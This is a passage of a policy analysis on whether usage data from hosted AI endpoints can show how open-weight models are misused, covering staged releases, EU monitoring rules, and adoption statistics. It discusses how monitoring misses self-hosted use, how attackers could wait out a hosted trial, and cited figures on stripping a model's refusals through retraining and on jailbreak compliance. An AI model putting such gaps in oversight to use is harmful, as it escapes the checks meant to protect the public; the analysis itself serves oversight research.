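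Companies also publish only some of the cases they find. Anthropic says it chose the operations in its September report because they were notable and new, and that they aren't typical. A company has less reason to describe common misuse, such as another request for help with a scam email. Serious and unusual cases therefore make up a larger share of published misuse than of all misuse.

The biases have exceptions, because evidence from one place can reveal misuse in another. CERT-UA found misuse of a hosted model by examining malware. Anthropic began investigating a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers, and OpenAI learned about work done outside ChatGPT from reports that a user wanted edited. Such leads are the best way to find cases a host would miss, but they depend on luck and attackers' mistakes, so the resulting sample isn't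 representative either.

### What the record supports for each kind of harm

Offenders in the dark-web communities that the IWF monitors probably generate sexual abuse imagery mostly on models they host themselves. The evidence for this is the offenders' own advice, the customised models they trade and the low cost of running an image model at home. People who use chatbots and simple image applications on the ordinary web rely instead on someone else's servers.

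LameHug, the clearest case of hacking with an open-weight model, ran through a hosted service. The cases with closed models show that states and criminals are willing to use monitored endpoints, sometimes with stolen keys. No comparable evidence shows how often hackers run open-weight models on their own machines, and such use would leave few traces elsewhere.

Influence operations leave public traces because they aim to reach an audience, but a social media post doesn't show which model wrote it. Anthropic can see operators preparing material with Claude, but says it can't see what happens once an operation goes live. In one case, a person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce false news stories and write prompts for pictures. Claude couldn't generate images, so this person probably took the prompts to another company's model, but Anthropic couldn't tell which one. The accounts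 in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) were discovered through their use of ChatGPT, which doesn't establish what other models they used.

Almost nothing is known about where people run open-weight models for fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several scams, but the scammers used ChatGPT rather than an open-weight model. A small model on a home computer can write a convincing message, so self-hosted fraud may be common. Victims can't tell from the message where the model ran, and police investigating the theft may have no reason to ask.

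Even fewer published cases involve biological or conventional weapons. Anthropic's September report covers both, again only for Claude. If someone sought the same help from an open-weight model on a private machine, investigators would probably learn of it only after finding the person some other way.

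## Which safety decisions can hosted usage data support?

Hosted data can support decisions about the hosted service and reveal kinds of misuse the developer had not expected. It can also give a developer a reason to hold back a model's weights. It can't show that a model whose weights are already public poses little risk, because some people use the model where no host records what they do.

### What developers undertake to monitor

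The European Union has the most detailed rules. Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with its AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the code's safety chapter.

The chapter requires signatories to carry out post-market monitoring, which means gathering information after release about whether the model's risks are still acceptable. Signatories that build their own products on the model must monitor its use in those products. The suggested methods also include collecting incident reports and checking software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use the model. The Code sets no separate monitoring duty for self-hosted copies, but malware and forums can reveal misuse that never reaches an endpoint. If most people ran a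 model elsewhere, its developer would learn little about it by studying only its own endpoint.

The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training an 8-billion-weight model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of the threshold. Most small models that people run at home therefore probably fall outside the monitoring duty.

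Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could close endpoints and download pages, but it couldn't delete the copies people already have. Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice in 2025.

Developers' documents mainly address whether to release a model. In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta committed not to release a model it rated high-risk unless it first reduced the risk. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, published with the weights, acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access.

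Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models, including gpt-oss, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and of several image and video models. They found no mention of releasing the model in stages for safety, or of methods for tracing copies after release. Developers may do either without documenting it.

Partnership on AI asks developers to watch public forums for misuse and hosts to monitor the inference they run. For models that people download and run locally, it acknowledges that "monitoring or reporting may be infeasible". It suggests that hosts, rather than developers, consider publishing reports on use and violations. Such reports would narrow the information gap between hosts and developers, but they would not cover self-hosted use.

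### Publishing the weights after a hosted trial

In a staged release, a developer offers the model only through an endpoint and studies what happens before deciding whether to publish the weights. Partnership on AI advises developers of models with unprecedented abilities to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access". Until others have the weights, the developer can retrain the model, tighten its safeguards or cancel the release. Someone could still steal or leak the weights during a restricted trial.

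Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 went through these stages quickly. The company opened hosted access on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In between, Britain's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking ability and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Neither institute describes the interval as a safety trial, and Moonshot AI may have had commercial reasons for it.

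The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. That is useful to know before release, and it came from deliberate testing rather than customer traffic. The hosted arrangement limited the institutes to a selection of their tests.

#### What a trial can find

Customers try things that testers did not think of, so their requests can reveal unexpected uses, new ways around the safeguards, and legitimate work that the filters block. Rare misuse is much harder to find, even if people behave exactly as they will after release.

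Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone who would use the model to attack hospitals, and 50,000 accounts take part in the trial. The expected number of attackers is 0.5, so the chance that the trial includes none is *e*^(−0.5), or 61 percent. If monitoring would catch only half of the attackers who joined, the chance that it finds none is 78 percent.

The developer doesn't know the true rate, so it has to estimate it from the clean record. When nobody among *n* people shows a trait, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence range for its rate is about 3 / *n*. Even with perfect detection, a clean trial of 50,000 accounts is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 6 in 100,000. If five million people later used the model, as many as 300 of them could be attackers at that rate.

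#### Why behavior changes afterwards

The calculation assumes that later users resemble the trial's customers. An attacker who knew Moonshot AI's schedule could have waited 11 days for a copy that nobody monitors. Someone who wanted the weights published would also have a reason to behave well during a trial.

People can also do things with downloaded weights that the trial didn't allow. A November report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warns that users can strip the safeguards from a leading model by Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, for a few thousand dollars of computing. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's account of the same report, gives an estimate of $4,400 and reports that the model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Monitoring the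 original model would have measured how people use a model that refuses most harmful requests.

Legitimate use also changes after release. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company would be absent from the trial but might become a heavy user once it can run the model itself. A developer could therefore underestimate both the benefits of release and the misuse.

A fine-tuning endpoint, which lets customers retrain the model on the developer's machines without receiving the weights, would help bring the trial closer to real conditions. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer using this as a step towards release would typically not restrict the training data, because it wants to observe realistic misuse. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. This argument works well for people who hide from filters, but less well for those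 who fear being identified. An account record could still lead the police to them, and they could still wait for the weights to be released.

Casper and colleagues also discuss split deployment, in which the user's machine runs some layers of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer could end the trial by switching off its part. But the two machines have to communicate for every token, which slows the model down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers from the answers they receive, and researchers don't yet know how the difficulty of reconstruction changes with the size of the model and the hidden part.

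A hosted trial provides stronger grounds for delaying the release of a model's weights than for going ahead. If investigators confirm that customers are using the model for serious attacks, the developer has good reason to expect the same people to continue after release, with fewer obstacles. If investigators find nothing, the developer knows only that no harm was detected among trial customers, and still has to establish what a hostile user could do with the weights.

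### Spotting new kinds of misuse

Hosted data works well for warning people about new kinds of misuse, because a single confirmed case is enough. An investigator who finds a customer using a model in a new kind of fraud can warn others without knowing how common the fraud is. The method could be just as useful to people who run the model themselves, so the warning may also help victims of self-hosted misuse.

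Hosts can also follow up on outside reports of misuse. After CERT-UA described LameHug, a host could have searched its stored prompts for the malware's written instructions and perhaps found other victims. A host with zero data retention would have had no stored prompts to search, but it could have watched for the instructions in new requests.

Hosts might be able to run a similar search after the attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Anyone can read the standing instructions in an open-source tool, so hosts could search their traffic for them, although an attacker could reword them. The model's name alone doesn't show whether the attacker used a hosted copy.

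Hosts may not share such findings, so a developer that relies on its own endpoint could be the last to learn of them. The chairmen recommend more sharing of threat information.

### Changing or withdrawing a hosted service

A host's usage records can support decisions about whether to add a filter, suspend customers or stop serving a model, because they describe the traffic those decisions will affect. The host doesn't need to know how people use the model on their own hardware. It can test a filter by applying it to a randomly chosen half of its customers and comparing confirmed misuse and wrongly blocked requests between the two halves. It can also act on a single grave incident without estimating how often such incidents occur.

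Usage records also help a host judge how much disruption withdrawing a model would cause. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the House committees it could take six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. A host that knew which customers depended on a model in this way could give them notice, or keep serving them under closer supervision while closing the endpoint to everyone else.

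A host that withdraws a model can measure whether misuse has fallen on its own service, but not whether it has fallen overall. OpenRouter lists 35 hosts for GLM 5.3, so if one withdrew the model, 34 would still offer it. Withdrawing it may still be right, because a company has reason not to run a model for an attacker even if the attacker can find another supplier.

### Declaring a released model's risk low

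A low rate of harmful requests at a developer's endpoint does not show that the released model poses little risk. Even if the developer correctly reports that only one in 100,000 requests was harmful, it would also need to know how severe each case was and have an upper limit on harm from self-hosted copies, which it cannot get from its logs.

Tests of the weights provide better grounds for safety decisions than usage data. They can show that a model is unable to do something wherever people run it, while usage data can show only that customers haven't been caught doing it. In September 2025, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models by running the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's endpoint. It found that, with a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. That result is close to DeepSeek's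 own figure for R1 without its filter, and far above the 4.3 percent DeepSeek measured with the filter on.

Before releasing a model, a developer can also retrain a copy to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in biology and hacking. It reported that the retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had rated below "high" capability in both areas. This is direct evidence of what a hostile self-hoster could achieve, provided that OpenAI retrained the model about as well as an attacker would.

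The Kimi K3 tests show how hard it can be to conclude from test results that a model poses little risk. UK AISI and CAISI gave the model 41 tasks based on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, but finished the attack in one of ten attempts. That one success may matter more than the average to an attacker who can try ten times.

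Test results also go out of date. An attacker can give an old model better tools or further training, and a developer that rated it safe at release can't update the downloaded copies. Hosted data can prompt a new assessment if customers start using the model for things the tests had suggested it couldn't do.

### How much can hosts achieve?

People who favour concentrating on hosts can argue that the leading models are so large that, for most people, renting GPUs to run one costs far more than paying a host. This gives most people a strong reason to use an endpoint, where their use can be monitored. State-linked attackers also sometimes use hosts when they could easily avoid them, as LameHug shows.

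The opposing view is that hosts miss the people who matter most. Offenders who make sexual abuse imagery can use small models offline, a well-funded attacker can rent machines for a single operation, and governments have their own hardware. IANS reports that the House committees found Chinese military plans to install models from four domestic developers on a network with no internet connection. Monitoring by commercial hosts would not reveal what that network is used for.

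The two views are compatible if they concern different harms. Monitoring is most useful against misuse that needs a large model and attracts many people with little money or skill. It helps least where a small model is enough or where a few capable people could do most of the damage. How much effort to put into hosts depends on which of these kinds of misuse is likely to cause more harm, and that can't be determined from a count of hosted requests.

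Others besides hosts can also act. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data before release, which makes some abilities harder to restore. Casper and colleagues cite successes with biological knowledge, but also a filtering attempt that had little effect on gpt-oss. Sites that share weights can remove versions modified to do harm, and GPU rental companies can check their customers' identities. These measures can do little about a working copy once someone has it on their own hardware.

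### Hosted data as official evidence of adoption

Governments also use hosted data to judge how widely foreign models have spread. The US government has asked CAISI to assess the adoption of foreign AI systems, among other things, and CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used requests through OpenRouter as one measure. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million requests in the four weeks after its release, about 25 percent more than the American open-weight model gpt-oss received in its first month. That puts gpt-oss at roughly 78 million.

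The count is sound evidence that OpenRouter's customers took up V3.1 quickly, but weaker evidence that V3.1 was more widely adopted overall. The smaller gpt-oss models fit on much cheaper hardware, and the 78 million excludes people who ran them at home. CAISI acknowledged that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", as quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

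CAISI's download figures suggest a different ranking from the OpenRouter comparison. CAISI first reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. In a later evaluation, from December 2025, it wrote that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had not been widely adopted. A month after release, the model had been downloaded 10 percent as often as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5 percent as often as gpt-oss at the same age. These figures imply that gpt-oss had more than twice R1's downloads in the first month. R1 and V3.1 are different models, so this doesn't contradict the OpenRouter comparison, but an official who used only one measure could reach a very different view of who was ahead.

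Downloads are also a poor measure of Kimi K2 Thinking's adoption because the model is too large for most people to run themselves. Hosted requests would have been a better measure. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it published results for ability and cost but not adoption.

Chinese sources also cite OpenRouter data. In August 2026, the state newspaper Global Times presented the service's rankings as evidence that developers worldwide were increasingly adopting Chinese models. Its article *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) reported 34.25 trillion tokens in a week for Chinese models and 9.17 trillion for American ones. Use of the American models had more than doubled that week, so the ratio of Chinese to American use would have been nearly twice as high a week earlier.

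#### The House report of November 2026

The House report was released on November 20, 2026, by two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, after an investigation that began in April. They open with the finding that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is "hard to track". According to Bot Mutiny, they also report that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year.

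The committees' best evidence came from asking companies directly. Airbnb told them that it runs customised Qwen models on American servers. Each day, one helps handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb has not paid any Chinese developer, so Alibaba's sales records would not show this use.

Even a complete token count would be a poor measure of how important Airbnb's use is. If each exchange took 2,000 tokens and each summary 5,000, Airbnb would use about 1.4 billion tokens a day, roughly one part in 21,000 of OpenRouter's traffic in November. A single busy group of programming agents could use as many tokens even if no member of the public depended on it.

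DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, had built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot AI model. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. In a usage log, requests to Composer 2 would have appeared under Anysphere's name.

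The three companies weren't chosen at random, so their answers don't show what share of American businesses use Chinese models. They do show that investigators with the authority to ask can learn about use that doesn't appear in any public ranking. The chairmen also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. The list would include models on a company's own servers as well as those on a host, but a buyer still wouldn't know how much the company used each model or for what.
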